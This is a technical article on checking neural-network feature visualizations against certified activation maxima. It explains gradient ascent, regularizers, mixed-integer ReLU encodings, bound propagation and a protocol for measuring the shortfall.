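# Checking feature visualizations against true activation maxima with exact solvers

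## Feature visualization and the maximum it is meant to find

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly those that process images. A researcher picks one unit in a trained network, searches for an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible, and infers from that image what the unit detects, such as fur or a curved edge. The search usually uses gradient ascent, which improves the image step by step but can stop at one that is better than all nearby images and still far from the best possible. Exact solvers, which come from mathematical optimization, can prove an upper bound on the unit's response to any allowed input. Researchers can compare this bound with the unit's response to the constructed image to check whether the image shows what most activates the unit.

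*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Researchers can search a large photo collection for the preferred stimuli of a neuron in an artificial network, but the collection may not contain the most informative image. And if the neuron responds to a photo of a bird on a branch, they can't tell from the photo whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Synthesizing an image instead avoids both problems.

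### Neurons and ReLUs

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, write a whole layer in one line:

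x_k = ReLU(W x_(k−1) + b)

Here x_k is the list of activations in layer k, W contains the weights, and b contains the biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, v), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets W and b, and feature visualization, which starts after training, does not change them.

The target neuron is the unit whose activation the search is meant to raise. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, the target may be the filter's response at one position or its total response across the image (a channel). It may also be the output score for a class such as "ladybug".

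### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the search as an optimization problem. Writing a(x) for the target neuron's activation on input x, they looked for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

that is, the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed length ρ. Without some such limit the problem can have no answer, because brightening an image without end may raise the activation without end. For a neuron in the first layer the solution needs no search. Its weighted sum is linear in the pixels, so the best input of a given length points in the same direction as the weights, and the optimal image is simply a scaled copy of the filter.

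Deeper neurons have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues climbed. They started from an image of random pixels and computed the gradient ∇a(x), which gives for each pixel the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel changes. Then they moved the image a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

The step size is η. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of images in the dataset, and they stopped when the activation barely increased. The method uses backpropagation, as in training, but updates the image instead of the weights.

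They tried this on two kinds of network, trained on 28 × 28 handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images, with nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and to similar activations. This surprised them, because a third-layer neuron's activation isn't guaranteed to have a single peak. They concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these particular functions had close to a single peak. On 20 × 20 patches, however, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. Their networks also used smooth sigmoid units rather than the ReLUs that later became standard.

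### From noise to legible pictures

On larger image classifiers, unaided gradient ascent produces images that look like fine-grained noise to a person. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a network classifies as a bell pepper. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) relate such patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a classifier. They trace the patterns partly to layers that skip or pool pixels, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

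Much of the later work proposed remedies. One is to maximize a(x) − R(x), where the penalty R(x) grows with roughness, for instance with the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that patterns which depend on exact pixel positions do not build up. Olah and colleagues also represented the image by its Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the picture. They scaled the coefficients so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and applied the gradient steps to them. Their standard recipe ran for 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 per cent.

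That recipe gives poor images on some newer architectures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) therefore fixed the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and optimized only the waves' positions. Other researchers search through the inputs of a second network that generates realistic images. The resulting images look natural, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

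All these changes make the images easier to read, and several also alter the quantity being maximized. The Fourier representation alone does not alter it. Olah and colleagues explain that it leaves the optima in place but changes which one the search climbs toward. They also found that the activation keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, and wrote that the search "hasn't converged, it's just moving very slowly". A finished visualization may therefore not even be at a local maximum.

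People infer a neuron's function from the picture they see, and a single picture can mislead them. In Olah and colleagues' study of the classifier GoogLeNet, the picture for one neuron showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. They decided that the neuron detected fur texture, and photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

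The method is still used. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies it to a network that predicts human brain activity from video. For each of seven brain regions, Bladon and Bent ran gradient ascent on Fourier coefficients for 3,000 steps from five random starts, the number limited by computing power, and took the run with the highest final activation as the main result. Images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, contained eyes, noses and jaw outlines. The best of them produced a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 produced by a photograph of a face. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) visualizes neurons in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. *SALVE* (2025) extends the technique from neurons to the features of a sparse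 autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Bladon and Bent's predicted response of 0.339 is far above the photograph's, so the predicted response can go at least that high. But the procedure does not rule out an image that reaches 0.35, or even 3.

### Local and global maxima

The input domain is the set of inputs the search may use, for example all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The true maximum, or global maximum, is the highest activation that any input in the domain produces. A local maximum is an input for which no nearby input produces a higher activation. Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current image, so it stays at a local maximum once it reaches one.

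*Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how each on-off pattern of the ReLUs in a network defines a flat-sided region of the input space, inside which the output is a linear function of the input. The gradient is constant within a region and changes abruptly at its border. It does not shrink gradually as the search nears a peak, so its size is not a reliable sign of how close the search is.

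Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, give an example with a single pixel x, which runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Let L be a leaky ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1, and let

f(x) = L(x) + L(−0.2x).

A white pixel gives 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, a black pixel gives −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and mid-grey gives 0. The function thus rises from mid-grey in both directions, so a search that starts on the light side ends at white with a value of 0.98, while one that starts on the dark side ends at black with a value of 0.1.

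When this function is summed over the 784 pixels of a handwritten-digit image, every image made only of black and white pixels is a local maximum, and there are 2^784 of them. A search from a random start turns about half the pixels white and reaches an activation near 423. Almost every start ends between 385 and 460, while the all-white image scores 768. Nine restarts would therefore reach similar activations, each about 45 per cent below the maximum, but the resulting pictures would look different from one another. Erhan and colleagues' pictures mostly looked alike, which is stronger evidence for a single peak than similar activations alone, but nine starts can also all lead to the same lower peak.

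Linse and colleagues found higher activations in a real classifier too. On ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on photographs, ordinary gradient ascent without regularization reached a mean activation of about 300 after 500 steps. When they changed how the gradient passes backward through the ReLUs, without changing the network's output, ascent reached about 330 in the same number of steps. The ordinary images had therefore fallen short of the maximum by at least 30 on average. This kind of search cannot establish how far short the new images fell.

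### Proving that nothing higher exists

The reached activation, which is the neuron's activation on the finished visualization, is a lower bound on the true maximum. Anyone can check it by running the network on that image. A certified upper bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the true maximum. The proof must cover every image in the domain, and there are 256^784 of them even at 28 × 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey, so it has to come from the network's equations rather than from testing each image. If the two bounds are equal, the visualization is optimal for that neuron and domain.

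The simplest tool is linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every local maximum of a linear program is also a global maximum, and standard software can solve very large programs and prove the answer optimal. Tong and colleagues point out that finding the best input within one linear region of a ReLU network is a linear program. The one-pixel function has two regions, dark and light, whose maxima are 0.1 and 0.98. Since these regions cover every possible pixel, 0.98 is the true maximum. This approach fails for a real network because there are too many regions, as each additional ReLU can multiply the number of on-off patterns to consider.

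A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Giving each ReLU a variable that is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on puts all the regions into a single problem. If the solver temporarily lets these variables take fractional values, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program whose optimum is at least as high as the true maximum, and so is an upper bound on it. The solver then lowers this bound by fixing the fractional variables at 0 or 1, case by case. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this guarantee with the local search that researchers ordinarily use to generate images from networks. However, maximizing the output of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large network, and most computer scientists expect that none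 exists.

Verifiers can also be used on this problem, though engineers built them to prove safety properties, such as that no slight change to an image alters its label. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines a verifier as a tool that either certifies that a property holds for all allowed inputs or returns a counterexample. To bound an activation a(x), one uses the verifier to check whether a(x) ≤ t for every x in the domain. If it certifies this, t is an upper bound. If it returns a counterexample, that input is a better visualization than any image that reaches only t, and one can repeat the check with a higher t.

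Many verifiers begin with bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that a ReLU whose range lies entirely above zero, or never rises above it, needs no further case distinction. The ranges are quick to compute but often too wide. For the one-pixel function, L(x) is at most 1 and L(−0.2x) is at most 0.2, which gives an upper bound of 1.2. This bound is valid but loose, because reaching it would require the pixel to be white and black at once. Current tools tighten such bounds while they search for better inputs. *E-Globe* (2026), for example, does both together and stops when the bound and the best value found differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

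### The question and the state of the evidence

There is little direct evidence about how far a finished visualization falls below the true maximum for a given neuron and input domain, or whether the image at the maximum would lead a person to interpret the neuron differently. In 2017, Fischetti and Jo computed provably optimal images for hidden units in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of eight neurons each. No published study appears to compare a modern visualization, made with penalties, random shifts and Fourier coefficients, with a certified bound for the same neuron over the same inputs.

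Most of the measurements come from related problems, such as attacking image classifiers and using networks as stand-ins for functions that are slow to compute. These problems also involve maximizing a network's output over a bounded set of inputs, but the size of that set and the network itself often differ from those in feature visualization. Tong and colleagues, for instance, ran their comparisons on untrained networks. Results from these problems suggest that gradient ascent can also get stuck in feature visualization, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does.

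## Defining the shortfall: which inputs, which objective, which bound

A check of a feature visualization involves four numbers, which always stand in the same order:

reached activation ≤ best activation known ≤ true maximum ≤ certified upper bound

The best known activation is the highest anyone has obtained from an allowed image, whether by restarting the search, trying photographs or using a solver. The true maximum usually stays unknown, unless the upper bound comes down to that value.

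The quantity of interest is the shortfall, which is the true maximum minus the reached activation. What one can compute is the certified gap, the certified upper bound minus the reached activation. The two differ by the bound slack, the distance from the true maximum up to the certified bound:

certified gap = shortfall + bound slack

The true maximum of Linse and colleagues' sum of 784 one-pixel functions is known to be 768. A typical search from a random start reaches 423. Simple bound propagation limits each pixel's contribution to 1.2, which gives an upper bound of 941. The certified gap is therefore 518, of which 345 is shortfall and 173 is slack. The all-white image is optimal, but the same bound leaves it with a certified gap of 173, so the bound alone can't show whether that image is optimal or 18 per cent below the maximum.

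Slack comes from shortcuts that make a bound faster to compute, such as relaxing some of the whole-number constraints, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a bound too loose to use. If we know only that a self-driving car's most extreme steering angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees, we can tell little about how the car will behave.

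So a large certified gap does not show that the search failed. To show that, one needs a better image:

best activation known − reached activation ≤ shortfall ≤ certified gap

If a second start in the pixel example reaches 460, the first image's shortfall is between 37 and 518. More searching can raise the lower figure, and more solving can reduce the upper one.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Absolute gaps are fine for comparing two images of the same neuron but misleading for comparing different neurons, because the units of activation are arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, a property that *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses in a proof. So if we multiply a hidden neuron's weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output stays the same, but the neuron's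 shortfall becomes ten times as large.

Dividing the certified gap by the upper bound removes this problem. For positive activations, dividing the reached activation by the upper bound also gives a guaranteed minimum for the fraction of the true maximum reached. For the random start above, this minimum is 45 per cent and the actual fraction is 55 per cent. But relative gaps are not meaningful when the upper bound is near zero or negative, which can happen with class scores and with activations measured before the ReLU. They also change when a constant is added to every score. A class score of 9 with a maximum of 10 is 10 per cent short. Adding 100 to every class score leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, but the same image is then less than 1 per cent short.

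A third option is to divide the gap by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation over a set of photographs. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) standardizes activations this way to compare neurons. Rescaling the neuron's activation or adding a constant to it does not change the result. But if the neuron hardly responds to any photograph in the set, its standard deviation is tiny, so even a trivial gap looks enormous.

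### The input domain

The true maximum depends on both the neuron and the input domain. In the one-pixel example, the maximum is 0.98, at white. If the domain contains only the dark half, from −1 to 0, the maximum is 0.1, at black. If the domain extends to 2, the maximum rises to 1.96, twice the activation at white.

The activation doubles here because the function has no biases. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves that if all biases in a ReLU network of any depth are zero, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Each weighted sum scales with its inputs, and each ReLU passes the factor on to the next layer. So if any image has a positive activation, the activation has no maximum over an unlimited domain.

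Biases do not generally stop an activation from growing without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that scaling an input x far enough brings it into a region where a ReLU network is a single affine function. From there on, the activation is vt + c, where t is the scaling factor and v and c are constants for that direction. If v is positive for even one direction, the activation has no upper limit. Some networks do have an upper limit. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, which peaks at 1.

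Pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) treat images as a bounded domain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Limiting each pixel to a range is also convenient for a solver. Strong and colleagues work with polytopes, which are flat-sided regions defined by linear inequalities, and a box of pixel limits is the simplest of these.

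The fixed length ‖x‖ = ρ that Erhan and colleagues used is less convenient because the surface of a sphere is not convex: a straight line between two points on it passes through the inside. Requiring only ‖x‖ ≤ ρ fills in the sphere and gives a convex quadratic constraint. In a network without biases, this leaves a positive maximum unchanged, because any image inside the sphere can be scaled up to the surface. With biases, the maximum over the filled sphere may be higher, in which case the bound has extra slack.

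The search and the bound must cover the same domain. Erhan and colleagues did not keep their pixels between 0 and 1; they tried this constraint on the handwritten digits and got worse results. Their images can therefore reach activations that no valid digit image produces, so comparing them with the maximum over valid images could give a negative shortfall.

The domain can also be a finite dataset, as *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) allows in its definition. Running the network on every image then finds the true maximum without a solver, but only for that dataset. Bykov and colleagues describe a neuron in CLIP ResNet50, a network trained to match images with text, whose synthetic image suggests *Star Wars*. The photo collection ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photos that most activate the neuron suggest a different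 concept. A domain of all images within set pixel limits avoids such omissions, but it also includes every possible pattern of noise within those limits, and one of these may well activate the neuron more than any legible picture.

### The cost of regularization

When a visualization method subtracts a penalty R(x) with a weight λ, the search maximizes

J(x) = a(x) − λR(x).

Let M be the true maximum of a, and let x_R be the image that maximizes J. The activation a(x_R) is often below M, even if the search finds x_R perfectly. The difference M − a(x_R) is the cost of the regularizer. It has a simple limit. Since x_R scores at least as well on J as x*, the image with activation M,

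M − a(x_R) ≤ λ(R(x*) − R(x_R)).

So the regularizer costs at most λ times the extra roughness, or whatever R measures, of the unregularized optimum.

Search failure is a separate matter and has to be measured on J, because activations alone can rank search results in the wrong order. With the penalty 0.98x², the best pixel for the one-pixel function is now a light grey, x = 0.5, with an activation of 0.49 and a score of 0.245. A search that ends there has found the best score, even though its activation is only half the maximum. A search from the dark side stops at about x = −0.05, with an activation of 0.005 and a score of 0.003, so it misses nearly all of the available score. A search that stopped at white would have the highest possible activation, 0.98, but a score of 0.

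To separate the effect of the regularizer from that of the search, one also solves the regularized problem exactly. If the certified upper bound on J equals the visualization's score, the search found a maximum of J, and the whole shortfall in activation is due to the regularizer. If a solver finds an image with a higher J, the search missed the maximum by at least that difference.

Some measurements suggest that making images plausible can lower their scores substantially. Fel and colleagues removed parts of the recipe for visualizing class scores in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Images made with Fourier coefficients and the usual random transformations scored 3.22 on average. Without the transformations the average was 12.4, so the standard images were at least 9 below the maximum on average. They conclude that there is a trade-off between plausible images and high scores. But they used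 gradient search for both sets of images, so part of the difference could come from the transformations making the search harder. We can't tell how much from these scores.

### Which regularizers a solver can handle

A mixed-integer program can represent a network exactly if the network's layers are piecewise linear. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) lists ReLU, leaky ReLU, maxout and convolutions as suitable. With convolutions, each filter represents many neurons, so the program is much larger than the filter's few weights suggest. GELU and SiLU, which are common in recent large models, are smooth and not piecewise linear. The same program must also represent the regularizer.

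Pixel limits are already linear constraints. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute pixel values, needs one extra variable t for each pixel value x, with t ≥ x and t ≥ −x. Because the objective subtracts t, at the optimum t takes its smallest allowed value, |x|. The same method works for anisotropic total variation, the sum of absolute differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours. A 28 × 28 image has 1,512 such pairs, so this adds 1,512 continuous variables to the program.

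An L2 penalty, the sum of squared pixel values, turns the program into a mixed-integer quadratic one, which many solvers accept. Blurring the image at each step also gives a quadratic penalty. *Feature Visualization* explains that blurring amounts to an L2 penalty on each Fourier coefficient, scaled by its frequency, and these coefficients are linear in the pixels. Other convex penalties can be approximated by a set of tangent lines. The tangents lie below the curve, so the program subtracts too little, and its optimum is still an upper bound on J.

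Nguyen and colleagues describe searches that apply a filter r to the image and then take a gradient step, x ← r(x) + η∇a(x), where r need not be differentiable. There may be no penalty R that matches such a filter, in which case a solver has no regularized objective to maximize. One can still compare the finished image's activation with the maximum of a(x), but one can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the filter and how much to search failure.

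Random transformations are awkward because there are so many of them. When the search shifts or rotates the image before each step, it in effect maximizes the average activation over all the transformed versions. Each transformation is linear, because for a fixed angle, shift and scale, each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. But each transformation needs its own copy of the network, and all the copies share one image. Olah and colleagues' recipe draws from 5 scales, 11 rotations and two rounds of shifts, of up to 16 and up to 8 pixels. If the shifts can go either way along both axes, that makes about 17 million combinations.

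A practical check would therefore use a fixed sample of perhaps ten transformations. The optimum for those ten tends to be higher than the optimum for all of them, because the image can be fitted to the sample, so the gap will overstate the search failure. Another bound takes less computation because it needs only one copy of the network. If every transformed image stays inside the domain, the average activation can't exceed M.

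An image generator can go in front of the network. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image G(h), and the search adjusts h. If G consists of ReLU layers, a(G(h)) is a deeper ReLU network, and the solver can maximize it over a box of codes. The resulting maximum covers only images the generator can produce.

MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues that keeps the strength of each wave at its natural average, is harder. The image is

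x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r holds the fixed strengths (magnitudes) and φ holds the waves' positions (phases). Since the magnitudes fix the total energy of the image, every MACO image has the same length, as in Erhan and colleagues' original problem.

The pixels are not linear in φ, but they are linear in u = cos φ and v = sin φ. The difficulty is the constraint u² + v² = 1 for each wave, which describes a circle and so is not convex. Allowing the whole disc, u² + v² ≤ 1, makes the constraint convex and gives a valid upper bound. However, the disc also allows images with waves weaker than the natural average, so the bound may be well above anything MACO could reach. To tighten it, a solver would have to split the circles into short arcs and treat the combinations of arcs separately.

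MACO also averages over random crops and added noise. In Fel and colleagues' experiment on FlexiViT, this lowered the score far more than fixing the magnitudes did. The full method scored 5.12, and removing the crops and noise raised the score to 11.7, close to the 12.4 of the unrestricted Fourier images. The lower score may be acceptable when the images are meant for people to interpret. In a study with 174 participants, people who saw MACO images were better than people who saw no visualization at predicting which of two partly covered photographs a network would respond to more strongly. Olah and colleagues' images gave no significant improvement.

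### Neurons, channels and class scores

The target may be one neuron at one position, a channel or a class score, and each has its own maximum. A single neuron in a convolutional network is the easiest to maximize exactly, because only part of the image can affect it. The solver can leave out every pixel and earlier neuron with no path to the target.

The average over a channel is still a linear objective. Since every position applies the same filters to its own patch of the image, an upper bound for a single neuron over all possible patches is also an upper bound for the channel average. This bound is usually loose because neighbouring patches overlap, so one image can rarely maximize the activation at every position. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* instead scores a channel by the sum of squared activations, which can favour a different image.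 For example, activations of 4 and 0 at two positions have a lower average than 2.5 and 2.5, but a higher sum of squares (16 against 12.5). The sum of squares is also harder for a solver to maximize because it is convex.

For classes, the target can be the raw score (the logit) or the probability that the network's final softmax function computes from all the scores. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) points out that verification can leave out the softmax, because the class with the largest score also has the largest probability. However, the image that maximizes a class's score may not maximize its probability. Lowering the other classes' scores also raises the probability, and Olah and colleagues found that this is often the easiest way to raise it. A high score also does not guarantee a high probability. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image with a high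 score for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. A linear compromise is to maximize the margin between the target's score and the highest competing score.

The choice between measuring the activation before or after the ReLU also matters. Erhan and colleagues used the weighted sum plus the bias, before the nonlinearity. For a single neuron, the same images are optimal either way if the maximum is positive, so the solver can drop the last ReLU. If the certified upper bound before the ReLU is zero or less, every image in the domain ties at zero after it. For a channel average, the choice can change which image is optimal. Values of 5 and −5 average 0 before the ReLU and 2.5 after it, while values of 1 and 1 average 1 in both cases.

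### A protocol for a fair check

1. Choose the neurons before looking at any results, preferably at random. For each, write down the layer, the position or channel rule, and whether the activation is before or after the ReLU.

2. Fix the input domain, including any rescaling of pixels that the network applies first. Save the visualization as a finished image, confirm that it lies in the domain, and run the network on that saved copy to get the reached activation.

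3. Write out the objective that the search maximized, with its penalties and transformations. Mark each part that a solver can represent exactly, each part that needs an approximation and each part that has no explicit objective.

4. Try to beat the visualization without proving anything. Run more starts and longer searches, with and without the regularizer, and test photographs from the domain. One can also use a solver for local search. Tong and colleagues describe MILP Walk, a method by Perakis and Tsiourvas that repeatedly solves small programs covering only the linear regions around the current image. According to Fang and Serra, this kind of thorough search tends to do better when the input is small, and faster, less thorough methods do better on large inputs.

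5. Test the solver setup on a network small enough to check by other means. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) did this for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. The maximum of such a network lies at a corner of the box or at a point where three planes cross, each plane being a face of the box or the boundary at which a ReLU switches on. That left 8,436 combinations to try. On 44 networks the mixed-integer program agreed with this enumeration to within 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

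6. Compute the certified upper bound on the plain activation, giving the solver the best image from step 4 as its starting point. Run the original network on any better image that the solver returns, and update the best activation known only if the network confirms the value.

7. Repeat steps 4 and 6 for the regularized objective over the same domain, as far as it can be written down. Compare scores on J with bounds on J, and never with bounds on a.

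8. Report the reached activation, the best activation known and the certified upper bound for every neuron, with the time limit and the standard deviation over photographs. Set a tolerance in advance. If the certified gap is within it, the visualization is as good as optimal. If the best activation known exceeds the reached activation by more than the tolerance, the shortfall is real. In all other cases the check is undecided, and the neuron stays in the results as undecided.

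## Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

A network's weighted sums are linear, so a mixed-integer program can include them unchanged. Only the ReLUs and some pooling layers need to be reformulated.

### Encoding a ReLU

Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, which is its weighted sum plus its bias, and let y = max(0, z) be its output. Suppose z stays between l and u for every image in the input domain, with l below zero and u above it. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable, because these bounds leave open whether it is on or off. Add a binary variable δ, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Four constraints then force y to the right value:

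y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, which y ≥ 0 allows only when z is not negative. The third constraint becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, which y ≥ z allows only when z is not positive. The fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is never below l. At z = 0 both settings give y = 0.

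This is the big-M formulation, named after the large constants (here u and −l) that switch a constraint off when it should not apply. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used encoding. Only unstable ReLUs need it, because the ReLU reduces to y = z if l is at least zero and to y = 0 if u is zero or less.

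Fischetti and Jo start instead by splitting z into a positive part y and a negative part s:

z = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

This alone does not determine y and s. If z = 2, then y = 2 and s = 0 is a solution, but so is y = 5 and s = 3. One of the two parts has to be zero, and a binary variable sets which one. Their binary is 1 when the ReLU is off, which forces y to zero, and 0 when it is on, which forces s to zero. This is the opposite of the convention for δ above, so in terms of δ, the solver turns these two rules into y ≤ uδ and s ≤ −l(1 − δ). Replacing s by y − z gives back the four constraints, so the two forms are equivalent. Fang and Serra use the same split but let 1 mean on, so anyone who combines code from different sources should check the convention.

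To find a neuron's true maximum, the solver maximizes the neuron's z subject to these constraints for every ReLU in the layers before it and to each pixel's allowed range. Fischetti and Jo point out that fixing the image also fixes every other variable, except the binary variable of a ReLU whose input is exactly zero. Any image in the domain, including a finished feature visualization, therefore gives the solver a valid starting solution. In many other problems with big-M constraints, finding any valid solution is hard.

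### Convolution and pooling

Convolutions use the same kinds of constraints, with a separate y, and often a separate δ, for every position of every filter. The smaller test network of Anderson and colleagues begins with four filters of 4 × 4 weights, which move across a 28 × 28 image two pixels at a time. Each filter has 13 × 13 positions, so the four filters, with 64 weights and four biases in total, produce 676 ReLUs.

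Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, is also linear. So are residual networks' shortcut connections and batch normalization, which after training only rescales and shifts each value.

Max pooling outputs the largest of several values v₁, …, v_m. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives each value a binary variable aᵢ, exactly one of which must be 1, and adds two constraints for each value:

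y ≥ vᵢ

y ≤ vᵢ + (Uᵢ − lᵢ)(1 − aᵢ)

Here lᵢ is the lower bound of vᵢ, and Uᵢ is the highest upper bound among the other values. For the value with aᵢ = 1, the constraints give y = vᵢ, and since y is at least as large as all the others, vᵢ is the maximum. For the rest, the right-hand side of the second constraint is at least Uᵢ, so that constraint excludes nothing. Tight bounds can also shrink this encoding. If one value lies between 2 and 5 and another between 0 and 1.5, the second can never be the maximum, so the encoding can omit it.

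### First-layer neurons need no solver

The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where b is the bias and the x's are pixels. Each pixel appears in only one term and can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever the others do. So z is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is white (1) and every pixel with a negative weight is black (0):

highest z = b + the sum of the positive weights

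lowest z = b + the sum of the negative weights

For example, with pixels between 0 and 1, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of −0.3, z ranges from −1.3 to 2.2. If the network rescales its pixels first, the same calculation uses the rescaled ranges.

The optimal image therefore needs only black and white pixels. Erhan and colleagues instead fix the image's length, which makes a scaled copy of the filter optimal.

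First-layer neurons are also an easy test of a visualization method, because anyone can work out their shortfall by adding up weights. Since z is linear in the pixels, plain gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower peak, so any shortfall must come from the penalties and transformations or from stopping too soon.

### Why loose bounds weaken the relaxation

For deeper layers, the quickest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic, a simple form of bound propagation. It applies the first-layer formula again, with the ranges of the previous layer's outputs in place of the pixel ranges. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that these bounds typically grow exponentially with depth, because interval arithmetic ignores that neurons may be unable to reach their extreme values on the same input.

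Loose bounds do not change the program's exact solution. They do weaken the linear relaxation, in which δ may be a fraction, and so can raise the solver's upper bounds. Eliminating δ from the last two constraints leaves a single one:

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against z, this is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that this line is an edge of the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. So for a given l and u, no linear constraint on y and z alone can shrink the triangle without excluding part of that graph. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows y to be as large as −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 5 for bounds of −10 and 10.

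The one-pixel function of Linse and colleagues shows the effect on a final bound. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 equals 0.1v + 0.9 max(0, v), so

f(x) = 0.08x + 0.9 max(0, x) + 0.9 max(0, −0.2x).

The exact bounds are −1 and 1 for the first ReLU, and −0.2 and 0.2 for the second. With these, the relaxation allows at most 0.44x + 0.54, which reaches its maximum of 0.98 at white. This is the true maximum, so one linear program proves that white is optimal. Interval arithmetic gave a looser bound of 1.2. Over 784 pixels, the relaxation's bound is 768 rather than 941, and the all-white image's certified gap of 173 disappears. But with looser bounds of −10 and 10 on the first ReLU, the relaxation's upper bound for a single pixel rises from 0.98 to 5.03.

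With loose bounds, the fractional values of δ also give the solver little information about which binary variable to fix next. In Fang and Serra's example, a ReLU has an upper bound of u = 1,000. The relaxation can satisfy y ≤ uδ with y = 1 and δ = 0.001, so δ is close to 0 ("off") even though the neuron is on.

### Tightening the bounds layer by layer

Before solving the main problem, Fischetti and Jo compute tighter bounds for each neuron, working through the layers in order. For each neuron, they remove the other neurons in its layer and all later layers, since none of these can affect it. They then solve the remaining program twice, once to maximize the positive part y and once to maximize the negative part s. The two maxima serve as bounds in the programs for the next layer. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so several computers can share the work, and the bounds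 can be saved for later use.

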